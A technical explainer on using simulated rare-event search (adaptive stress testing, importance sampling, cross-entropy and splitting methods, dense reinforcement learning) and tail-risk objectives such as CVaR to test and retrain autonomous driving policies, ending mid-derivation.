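# Using simulated failure risk to train autonomous driving policies

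## From a simulated crash to a change in the driving policy

Autonomous vehicles increasingly rely on software that has learned to drive from data, and developers do much of their safety testing in simulation. Road testing alone can't show whether such a vehicle is safe, because serious crashes are rare. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) cites an estimate that a vehicle would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its safety. In a simulator, an automated search can find situations in which the software crashes and estimate how often they would arise in ordinary traffic. Developers can then train the software on those situations so that it crashes less often in the next test. It is harder to determine whether this training also makes the vehicle safer on real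 roads.

### How a driving policy learns

The driving policy is the learned part of the software. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. The observations may be camera images or a bare description of the scene, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The actions may be pedal and steering commands, or a planned path for the next few seconds that a separate controller follows. Researchers use the term "ego vehicle" for the vehicle that the policy drives, to distinguish it from other traffic.

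Most policies start with imitation learning. Developers record human driving, pair each observation with what the human did next, and adjust the policy to minimise the average difference between its output and the human's. The resulting policy drives reasonably well but has known weaknesses. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) points out that small errors compound. A car that drifts slightly off the lane centre reaches a position that is rare in the recordings, drifts a little further, and may end up off the road. The paper also notes that the training loss measures distance from the human's path, not danger. A path that ends two metres short of where the human stopped has the same error as one that ends two metres beyond it, but only the second may hit the car in front. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) adds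 that critical events are scarce in real driving data.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The policy drives in the simulator, in runs called rollouts, and a formula chosen by the developers, the reward, adds or subtracts points at each step. The policy update then changes the policy's parameters so that actions which earned more than expected become more likely. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, trained an adaptive cruise control this way. Their reward depends on the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the ego's speed. A time gap between 0.8 and 2.0 seconds earns up to 2 points per step, and speed earns up to 5 more. Jerky driving and time gaps outside that range lose points. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the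 run. That penalty is smaller than the reward for two steps of ideal driving, and most of the deterrent comes from the points that the policy can no longer earn once the run is over. Their update rule, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive to shift the probability of an action by more than 20% in one round.

Many developers now pre-train a policy by imitation and then refine it in post-training, usually by reinforcement learning in simulation. The post-training objective often includes a penalty for moving far from the imitation-learned policy, which protects the skills the policy already has. Imitation is not strictly necessary, though. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and no human data.

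### What a simulator contains

A driving simulator needs a map of the road, a model of the sensor output, a model of how the vehicle moves, and other road users. Developers simplify each of these differently. O'Kelly and colleagues rendered camera images with a game engine so that they could test perception and control together. Gigaflow, the simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some random noise, instead of images. This simplification lets 38,400 simulated worlds run in parallel. A common model of vehicle motion is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front and one rear wheel in line and computes its path from steering and acceleration, leaving out tyre grip.

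The other road users are the hardest part to get right. In log replay, each of them repeats the path that a real road user took in a recording. The paths are realistic but nobody reacts, so if the ego brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive straight into it. Rule-based traffic reacts by formula. In the widely used Intelligent Driver Model, a car with speed v, desired speed v_d and gap d to the car ahead accelerates at

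a = a_max × [1 − (v / v_d)⁴ − (d* / d)²]

where the desired gap d* grows with the car's speed and with the speed at which it is closing in. On an open road the car speeds up towards v_d, and once its gap shrinks below d* it brakes. Such drivers are never distracted and never in a hurry. Learned traffic comes from models trained on recordings of people: O'Kelly and colleagues used highway videos from the US Department of Transportation, and trained an ensemble of driver models so that the simulated drivers would differ from one another. Gigaflow relies on self-play, in which the policy under training controls every road user, with settings that make some of them cautious and a rare few willing to drive against the flow of traffic. Rule-based, learned and self-play drivers can all respond to the ego, which is what "reactive" traffic means.

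In closed-loop simulation, the policy acts, observes how the scene has changed, and acts again, often ten times a second. In open-loop evaluation, its actions never change what it observes. The traditional open-loop test, which measures how far a planned path lies from the human driver's, is a poor one. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that about 75% of the scenarios in the popular nuScenes dataset are trivial straight driving, and that a small network ignoring the cameras achieved errors as low as the state of the art on that dataset.

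The NAVSIM benchmark, which that paper introduced, is a compromise. The policy receives one recorded moment and outputs a four-second plan. The simulator then moves the ego vehicle along the plan, replays the recorded paths of other road users, and checks for collisions. The policy receives no new observations during those four seconds, so the evaluation is still open-loop despite the simulated crashes, and, as *BLUE* (2026) acknowledges, it does not model compounding errors.

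### The braking car

A scenario is everything that determines a simulated run except the policy. For example, the ego follows another car on a straight road, and the lead car brakes to a standstill. Four numbers define this scenario: the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, and the lead car's braking strength. Dagdanov and colleagues describe their cruise-control scenarios in almost the same way, but use the lead car's target speed instead of its braking strength. In our example, both cars start at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the lead car brakes hard, at 8 m/s². The ego holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 6 m/s².

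The lead car stops after 25 m. The ego car covers 20 m before it starts to brake and another 33.3 m while braking, for a total of 53.3 m, so it avoids contact only if the initial gap was more than 28.3 m.

Recording only whether the cars collide treats a near miss the same as a safe run. Testers therefore use a safety function, which gives each run a single number that is low when the run was dangerous. The standard choice is the smallest time-to-collision. At each moment the simulator divides the gap by its closing speed, and it keeps the lowest value from the run. Norden and colleagues list other safety functions, such as the minimum distance to any object. A run fails when the number falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 seconds, the ego passes the test from an initial gap of 35 m, where its smallest time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds. It fails from 30 m (0.75 seconds),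 although the cars never touch. From 25 m it hits the lead car at about 6 m/s.

How much this matters depends on how often cars brake like that. The base distribution assigns each scenario its probability in ordinary traffic. In the notation of O'Kelly and colleagues, the failure probability is

p = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ )

where X is a scenario drawn from the base distribution P₀, f is the safety function and γ the threshold. To put invented numbers on it: suppose that one stop in 1,000 is as hard as this one, that all gentler stops end well, and that in 40% of the hard stops the gap is below 30.8 m, the point at which the smallest time-to-collision reaches 0.9 seconds. Then p is 4 in 10,000 stops.

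### The PDM Score, and what an average hides

Much of the recent work on driving policies reports a different number, the PDM Score (PDMS) of the NAVSIM benchmark. PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same formula to choose between candidate paths:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2024) gives the exact scoring rules. NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego causes a collision with a road user, ½ if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. The ego is at fault if it runs into the car ahead, but not if another car runs into it while it is stationary. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the ego leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise. EP (ego progress) is the distance the ego covers along the route as a share of the distance the rule-based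 planner could safely cover. TTC (time-to-collision) is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above 0.9 seconds throughout, and 0 otherwise. C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within comfort limits.

The braking car example also works here if we treat the ego's one-second delay and its braking as the plan it committed to at the start. We assume that progress is 0.9 in the runs without contact and that braking at 6 m/s² exceeds a comfort limit.

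| Gap at start | Outcome | NC | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | stops in time | 1 | 1 | (4.5 + 5 + 0) / 12 = 0.79 |
| 30 m | near miss | 1 | 0 | (4.5 + 0 + 0) / 12 = 0.38 |
| 25 m | rear-end collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Vault* (2026) describes a later version of the score, EPDMS, which also multiplies by checks for driving direction and traffic lights. It adds lane keeping and a second comfort term to the average. Both versions have defects that become apparent when developers train on them.

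The benchmark reports the mean score over all scenes, which can obscure rare crashes. Suppose one policy scores 0.90 in every ordinary run but crashes once in 1,000 runs and scores 0 in that run. Its mean is 0.8991. A second policy that never crashes but drives a little more slowly, scoring 0.89 in every run, would rank lower. Averages on real driving data can also obscure unsafe behavior. On the full dataset behind NAVSIM, a dummy policy that holds its speed and heading, and would hit the braking car from any gap, scored 79 out of 100, compared with 91 for the human drivers. After the benchmark's designers filtered out easy scenes and those with faulty annotations, the dummy scored 22 and the humans 95.

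Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it maximises the average reward. A crash that happens once in 10,000 runs contributes only one ten-thousandth of its penalty to that average, so a slight gain in speed across all runs can outweigh it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that uneventful driving came to dominate their training data and taught the policy almost nothing, so they discarded up to 80% of the samples. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared free-flowing highway traffic with scenarios built around a particular interaction, such as a lead car braking, and found that the purpose-built scenarios gave a richer learning signal. Another remedy is to change the objective, for instance to minimise CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of runs.

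### Once round the loop

Dagdanov and colleagues describe the procedure as a cycle. Developers first train a policy, which in the braking example waits a second before it brakes. They then run a search program that varies the speeds, the gap and the braking strength, simulates each combination, and uses the results to look for combinations with a low time-to-collision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals for such a program: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, or estimating the overall failure probability.

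The next step is to estimate the failure probability p. Drawing scenarios at random from the base distribution works in principle, but O'Kelly and colleagues show that it takes roughly 1/(p·ε²) runs to get within a relative error ε. For p = 4 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, that is 250,000 runs, so testers use methods that sample dangerous scenarios more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

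The findings then go back into training. Dagdanov and colleagues stored the scenarios from each search in a library and drew on it when they resumed training from the previous parameters. Suppose the policy learns to brake after half a second instead of a full second. The gap it needs to stay above the threshold then falls from 30.8 m to 20.8 m. If only 10% of hard stops begin with a smaller gap than that, p falls from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

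Finally, the developers test the changed policy, which requires a new search for failures. Norden and colleagues warn that testing on a fixed set of known failures leads to overfitting and false confidence, since a policy's weak points change as the policy does. The retest also takes more simulation than the first test. At p = 1 in 10,000, random sampling needs a million runs for the same precision, and the number rises with each further improvement.

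### Four premises

The case for training on simulated failures holds only if four things are true.

1. The search finds the failures that matter and estimates their frequency. O'Kelly and colleagues concede that the failure probability means something only insofar as testers can estimate the base distribution. If hard stops are ten times as common on real roads as the base distribution assumes, the estimate for the braking car is ten times too low.

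2. Training can lower that estimate. A policy that learns to brake sooner for the car ahead could also learn to brake for shadows, and swap one kind of collision for another.

3. The policy could have avoided the failures on which it trains. From a gap of 8 m, an ego that cannot brake harder than 6 m/s² or swerve hits the lead car even if both start braking at the same instant, and there is nothing in that run to learn. Such cases may be common. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined 187 collisions of their policy in one benchmark and judged that it could have avoided five of them. In most of the others, another car behaved in a way that left no escape, or the run began with the ego already in collision.

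4. A lower estimate still means lower risk on the road after training has optimised it. Suppose the simulated brakes always deliver 6 m/s² and the real ones deliver 5. The retrained policy then stops safely from a gap of 24 m in the simulator and crashes from the same gap on the road. If the reward also favours progress, training may push the policy towards exactly such gaps, because in the simulator they cost nothing.

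## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

The first premise, that a search finds the failures that matter and estimates their frequency, covers three different outputs. In the braking car example, one program might return a single failure in which the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² from a gap of 12 m and the ego hits it. Another might return the failure most likely to occur in ordinary traffic, which would have a gap just under 30.8 m if drivers seldom follow closely. A third might return no scenario, only a failure probability of 4 in 10,000. A developer needs scenarios to train on and a probability to tell whether training has helped, but a program built to provide one is often poor at providing the other.

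### Falsification: finding any failure

Falsification is the search for any scenario in which the policy breaks a stated requirement, such as keeping at least 1 m from every other vehicle. A common approach turns the requirement into a number called its robustness, which is positive if the policy meets the requirement throughout the run and negative if it breaks it. For the 1 m requirement, the robustness is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run, minus 1 m. An optimiser then varies the scenario to lower the robustness. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) contrasts falsification with formal verification, which can prove that no failure exists but has difficulty with large systems. Falsification can handle much larger systems, but it cannot prove that no failure exists when the search finds none.

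The optimiser can be a learned driver. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to drive a car ahead of several others, which ran adaptive cruise control with rule-based lane changing. The adversary received laser-scanner readings and controlled its car's throttle and steering. It succeeded if it caused an accident among the cars behind while staying safe itself, and it was also rewarded along the way for speed and forward progress.

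In 1,000 runs on a multi-lane highway, this adversary produced about 155 failures, against 118 for the cross-entropy method, a sampling technique explained below. In a single-lane platoon it did much worse, with 104 against 528. Its runs were also slower. On the highway they took 7.2 seconds each, against 2.2 for the cross-entropy method, so the adversary needed about 47 seconds of computing per failure and the cross-entropy method 19. Chang and colleagues conclude that the adversary's failures are more realistic, because its driving on the highway was closer to that of a non-adversarial driver. However, the difference is smaller than the spread between their four repetitions, so it is weak evidence. The adversary's clearer advantage is that it can produce manoeuvres for which nobody wrote a template, whereas the cross-entropy method fills in the details of an existing one.

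Falsification doesn't consider how likely its scenarios are. An adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment, and some of these crashes would be unavoidable under any policy. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the lack of likelihoods a serious gap, because developers need them to decide which failures to fix first.

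### Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing keeps the adversary but makes it pay for improbable events. Lee and colleagues set the search up as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent here is the adversary, and the driving policy is part of the environment that the adversary is trying to exploit:

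- The state s is the full state of the simulator, including the ego vehicle.
- The action x is a set of disturbances for the next time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading.
- The transition runs the simulator, with the driving policy inside it, for one step.
- The reward is a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure, and −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came. At every other step it is log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of that disturbance under the base distribution.

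The adversary maximises a sum, but the probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of the probabilities at each step. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The miss distance guides the adversary before it has found any failure. If the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, the adversary first finds a failure and then makes it as probable as it can. The bonus does not depend on severity, so it is the same for a scraped bumper and a fatal collision.

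In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied this to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind. The adversary chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The base distribution for each of these was a bell curve centred on zero, so on average a pedestrian keeps walking in a straight line and the measurements are correct.

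If disturbances follow a bell curve, a disturbance of k standard deviations lowers the adversary's score by k²/2 points compared with no disturbance. One sensor error of three standard deviations lowers the score by 4.5 points, while three errors of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 in total. The search therefore favors small disturbances that add up. Koren and colleagues report that an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those a tree search found, with fewer calls to the simulator.

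"Most likely" here means most likely under the assumed model, which can be badly wrong. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. Under that assumption, ten successive errors of two standard deviations carry a total penalty of 20 points, which makes the sequence about 500 million times less likely than ten steps without error. But a camera dazzled by low sun may make the same error for a whole second. A persistent error like that is really one event with a penalty of 2 points, only about seven times less likely than no error. A search with the wrong model would miss this ordinary cause of crashes.

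The method does not need access to the simulator's internals. The adversary can choose the seeds of the random number generator, replay a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier point, and learn from the probability, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system this way. They also developed a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. Comparing a retrained driving policy with its old version this way would mean searching for crashes that the old version avoided.

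The probability of a policy's most likely failure is a poor guide to how often the policy fails. Suppose that policy A has a single failing sequence, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and that policy B has 10,000 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. B's most likely failure is 100 times less likely than A's, yet B fails once in 1,000 runs, compared with once in 100,000 for A. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that falsification and adaptive stress testing may both converge on one type of failure and leave the rest unexplored.

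### Failure probability and importance sampling

The failure probability p covers every scenario in which the policy fails. Suppose a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and the policy fails in 10% of those runs and in no others. Then p is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo, draws scenarios at random from the base distribution. By the earlier formula, 1/(p·ε²), it needs about 10 million runs for a relative standard error (the typical size of the error as a fraction of p) of 10%. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, the number needed to estimate any rare frequency this precisely. Only about 1,000 of the runs would contain the hazard, and the other 9,999,000 have no bearing on the result in this example.

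Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution q, the proposal, in which dangerous scenarios are more common. It then multiplies each failure by a weight that undoes the change:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × [1 if run i failed, otherwise 0], with w(x) = p₀(x) / q(x)

where N is the number of runs and p₀(x) is the probability of scenario x in the base distribution. If the proposal puts the hazard in half of all runs, a run with the hazard has the weight 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Now 5% of all runs fail, and 5% × 0.0002 is 0.00001, as before. The variance of one run's contribution, divided by p², is

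(0.05 × 0.0002² − p²) / p² = 19

so a relative standard error of 10% takes 19 / 0.1² = 1,900 runs. About 950 of them contain the hazard and about 95 end in failure. The saving over plain sampling is a factor of more than 5,000.

Putting the hazard in every run would bring the number down further, to 900, but the test would then include no ordinary runs. Corso and colleagues state that the estimate is right on average as long as the proposal leaves some chance of every scenario that can both occur and end in failure. They also describe a safeguard called defensive importance sampling, which includes the base distribution among the proposals. If the base distribution makes up half of the mixture, no weight can exceed 2, which limits how far a single surprising run can distort the result.

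The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so one run would give the exact answer. But constructing that proposal requires already knowing p, so testers try to approach it step by step.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the average gap and the average braking strength. It repeats four steps:

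1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Sort the runs by the safety function, and set a temporary threshold so that the most dangerous few percent lie below it. The temporary threshold never goes below the real one.
3. Weight those dangerous runs by p₀/q, and adjust the parameters so that the proposal makes such runs as likely as possible.
4. Start again from the new proposal.

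A first batch of 1,000 ordinary stops for the braking car may contain no failures, but it will contain a few dozen uncomfortable stops, mostly with short gaps and firm braking. The next batch has more short gaps and firm braking, and its worst runs come closer to failure. After several rounds, the temporary threshold reaches the real failure threshold. The tester then draws a final batch and computes the weighted estimate.

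O'Kelly and colleagues used this method on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the ego and five other cars. A scenario consisted of the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 numbers that set how the other drivers behave, for about 500 dimensions in total. The researchers tightly limited how far the proposal could shift, partly for numerical stability and partly so that the other drivers would still behave reasonably like humans. Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed the ego in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sideswipes were also common, partly because the safety function measured time-to-collision from the ego's centre, which gave lower values for contact from the side than from the front or rear.

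Sampling from the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The table gives estimates of how often the rarest event in the main comparison, a minimum time-to-collision of 0.14 seconds or less, occurs with a policy that perceives the road by laser scanner.

| Method | Runs to learn the proposal | Runs to estimate | Failures per million | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
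| Plain sampling | none | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 25% |
| Plain sampling | none | 100,000 | 20.0 | 71% |
| Cross-entropy method | 500,000 | 100,000 | 19.8 | 45% |

With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy method is clearly more precise than plain sampling, but learning its proposal took another 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had an error of about 37%, lower than the cross-entropy method's 45%. For a second policy, which drives from camera images, the researchers learned the proposal with 20,000 runs, and the two methods are about equally efficient when those runs are counted. The cross-entropy method is more efficient when failures are rarer than in these tests, or when the tester can use the same proposal many times.

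The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low, which would be a worse problem than inefficiency. The paper reports eight comparisons of the two methods across the two policies, and the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the plain one in seven of them. For a time-to-collision of 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is 1,080 failures per million and the plain estimate is 1,330, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons overlap, so this pattern may be chance, but it could also arise if the proposal rarely reached some kinds of failure.

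### Adaptive multilevel splitting

A proposal with a few adjustable parameters fits badly when dangerous scenarios form several separate clusters. Adaptive multilevel splitting needs no such family. It rests on the fact that a small probability is a product of larger ones: the chance that time-to-collision falls below 0.9 seconds is the chance that it falls below 4 seconds, times the chance that it falls below 2.5 given that it fell below 4, and so on down. The procedure works like this:

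1. Draw N scenarios from the base distribution and simulate them.
2. Set a level at the safety value that separates the most dangerous 10% from the rest, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N scenarios again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random and simulate it. Keep the change only if the run is still below the level, and reject some of the changes that lead to less probable scenarios, so that the copies continue to follow the base distribution among runs below that level.
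5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the real threshold.

Each completed level multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so a failure probability of 0.00001 takes five levels. If the copies were independent, a relative standard error of 10% would take about 4,500 scenarios per level, or 22,500 runs in all. Copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so the real number is higher. Splitting therefore takes more runs than the 1,900 in the worked example, but the tester in that example already knew which hazard to look for, while splitting also has to find the hazard.

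It can do so only if the safety function changes gradually on the way to failure. A lead car that brakes a little harder each time gives ever smaller times-to-collision. There is no such gradual change with a pedestrian hidden behind a van, because a run in which the pedestrian almost steps out looks the same as a run with no pedestrian. A type of failure can also be lost early. With 1,000 scenarios per level, 100 are kept after the first cut, and if none of them is heading towards a particular kind of crash, the later levels are unlikely to recover it.

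### Learning where a policy fails from its weaker versions

Both of these methods need a safety function that distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable run. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied the harder case in which the tester learns only whether the run failed. Their simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts after training on fewer than 300,000. Plain testing would have needed more runs than the humanoid's entire training to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

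To solve this, the researchers used data from the policy's training. Early in training a policy fails often, and often in situations that remain difficult for it later. The researchers recorded the starting conditions and outcomes of the training runs, and trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then used the network to estimate how likely the final policy was to fail in different situations. The exact probabilities matter little here, because the network still ranks the situations correctly if it overestimates every probability by the same factor.

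To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. To estimate the failure probability, the tester draws starting conditions from the base distribution and accepts each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. The tester then weights the results as in importance sampling. The square root is the best choice when the outcome is partly random. With it, the tester accepts a condition with a predicted risk of 1% a tenth as often as one that is certain to fail, rather than a hundredth as often.

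Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and on a car in a racing simulator. For the car, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The car did not have to deal with traffic, so the task was much simpler than driving on a road.

| Task | Median saving in finding one failure | Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3 (95% confidence): plain | With the predictor |
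|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 198 times fewer runs | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 3,100 times fewer runs | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The saving is far larger for search than for estimation, where it is 14-fold and 34-fold. A search can stop at the first failure, but estimation requires sampling every kind of failure, including those the predictor rates as unlikely. Measured in computing time, including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

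The researchers also tried rerunning the situations in which the policy had failed during training. For one humanoid, this found no failures because the policy had learned to handle those situations, though it still fell in others. The predictor can find these remaining failures only if the final policy fails in ways related to its earlier versions, which the paper states as an assumption. Retraining may break that assumption, so the predictor probably needs new data after each round.

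### Dense reinforcement learning for testing

Danger in traffic develops over many steps, which creates a problem for importance sampling. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p₀/q at every step. If a run has 200 steps and each ratio is 0.9 or 1.1, the product can range from less than a billionth to more than a hundred million. A few runs with very large weights would then largely determine the estimate.

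*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) solves this by altering the background vehicles' behavior only at critical moments. For nearly the whole run, they behave as recorded drivers do, so the ratio is 1 and the weight doesn't change. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in.

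Training such a network is difficult because almost all of ordinary driving is irrelevant to crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical time steps from the training data and connects the critical ones, so that the reward at the end of a run reaches the moments that led to it. In a trial where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress on the same task.

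To estimate how often crashes occur, rather than only cause them, Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance of the estimate, so that the network learns to make the estimate precise. They collected training data with a fixed behaviour policy. When they used the network's own current policy instead, the number of crashes in training went up and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

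On a simulated two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 190 million tests of 400 m each to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. The trained environment needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about 1 in 300 tests in that environment, and weighting the results recovered the ordinary-traffic rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests. The types and severities of crashes also matched, though plain sampling produced only about 37 crashes for comparison. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for plain sampling.

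### What biases the estimate

All these figures assume that the proposal covers every important type of failure. If the policy in the worked example also fails in 1 in 100,000 ordinary runs, for a reason nobody anticipated, the true failure probability rises to 2 in 100,000. The test with 1,900 runs includes 950 ordinary ones, and the chance that any of them shows the new failure is about 1%. In 99 cases out of 100, the test will give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true value, with an error bar of about 10%. In the remaining case, a single failure with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate to more than 50 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, which means only that its average over many repetitions is correct, and a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get too low a number.

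Testers often use a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the vehicle under test, to build the proposal distribution from which they sample test situations. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Bai et al., 2024) shows how this can fail in simulated overtaking. When the surrogate was more cautious than the vehicle, the tests left out situations that were dangerous for the vehicle but not for the surrogate, and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. A mixture of three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious styles estimated the rate correctly for all three vehicles tested. For one vehicle, this took 4.5 million tests, compared with 123 million for plain sampling. Adjusting the mixture to that vehicle reduced the number to 2.8 million.

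The same mismatch can arise between a policy and its retrained successor. A proposal fitted to the old policy concentrates on the old weaknesses, which training has reduced. If the new policy has acquired new weaknesses, the test will seldom sample them, and the improvement will look larger than it is. For their own method, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided test and using the plain-sampling result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the computation and protects against common failures that the guided test has missed, but not against rare ones.

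An error in the base distribution is harder to detect, because more runs only narrow the error bar around the wrong value. With importance sampling, a tester who later learns that the hazard in the worked example actually occurs in 1 run in 2,000 can change the weight from 0.0002 to 0.001 and recompute the result from the stored runs.

But often nobody knows the true frequency. O'Kelly and colleagues assumed the distributions of starting positions and speeds. They note that the highway videos they used to build their driver models don't show how people behave around an autonomous vehicle. Feng and colleagues vary the road layout and the moving vehicles but not the weather, so a crash rate from their environment doesn't cover icy roads.

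Errors in the base distribution can reverse a comparison between policies if they are larger for some hazards than for others. If the distribution were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the comparison would still hold. Suppose that retraining cuts failures in the pedestrian hazard from 10% to 2%, but introduces a 1% failure rate in a second hazard, such as debris on the road, that the old policy always handled. If the tester assumes that each hazard occurs in 1 run in 10,000, the estimated failure probability falls from 10 to 3 in a million. If debris is actually twenty times as common as the tester assumes, the true failure probability rises from 10 to 22 in a million.

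## Tail risk as a training objective

A search finds crashes and estimates how often they occur, but training requires a single number to optimize, and that number determines which crashes the policy learns to avoid. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which rare crashes barely affect. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning instead optimizes a quantity that depends mainly on the worst runs.

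### Expected loss, value at risk and CVaR

Let L be the loss of a run, a number that is higher the worse the run went. The expected loss is the average of L under the base distribution. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the loss at which the worst fraction α of runs begins. With α = 0.1%, one run in 1,000 does at least that badly. CVaR is the average loss within that worst fraction:

CVaR = E[ L | L ≥ VaR ]

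Suppose a loss of 1 represents a scraped bumper and a loss of 100 represents a crash with serious injuries. Policy B drives a little more slowly than policy A, which adds 0.02 to its loss in every uneventful run.

| | Uneventful run | Scrape (loss 1) | Serious crash (loss 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 99.9%, loss 0 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Policy B | 99.9%, loss 0.02 | 0.098% | 0.002% |

A's expected loss is 0.0009 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.0109. B's is 0.0230, most of it from driving slowly. A is therefore better by expected loss, although it causes five times as many serious crashes. B is better by CVaR over the worst 0.1% of runs, which for both policies are the scrapes and the crashes. One in ten of these runs is a serious crash under A, so the average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Under B it is one in fifty, and the average is 2.98.

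The other common measures are the same for both policies. Both have a failure probability of 0.1% if any contact counts as a failure, a VaR of 1, and a worst case of 100. Failure probability leaves out severity, VaR leaves out everything beyond the point where the tail begins, and the worst case leaves out frequency. The worst case is also likely to be the same for every policy, because an adversary with enough freedom can nearly always force a crash. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) add in *RACER* that the worst case is very noisy to estimate.

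CVaR and failure probability can move in opposite directions. A third policy that scrapes its bumper in 0.2% of runs and never has a serious crash has a CVaR of 1, which is better than A's or B's, but its failure probability is twice theirs. A developer who trained on CVaR and then tested for failure probability would conclude that the training had made the policy worse.

### The gradient of CVaR

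Reinforcement learning by policy gradient changes the policy's parameters θ in small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out that direction for CVaR. They used rewards; the version here uses losses. Write f(ℓ; θ) for the probability density of the loss and v for the VaR. Then

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ ℓ f(ℓ; θ) dℓ, with the integral running over all losses above v.

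A change in θ has two effects. It makes some losses more or less likely, and it moves the threshold v. Writing ∂ for the derivative with respect to θ,

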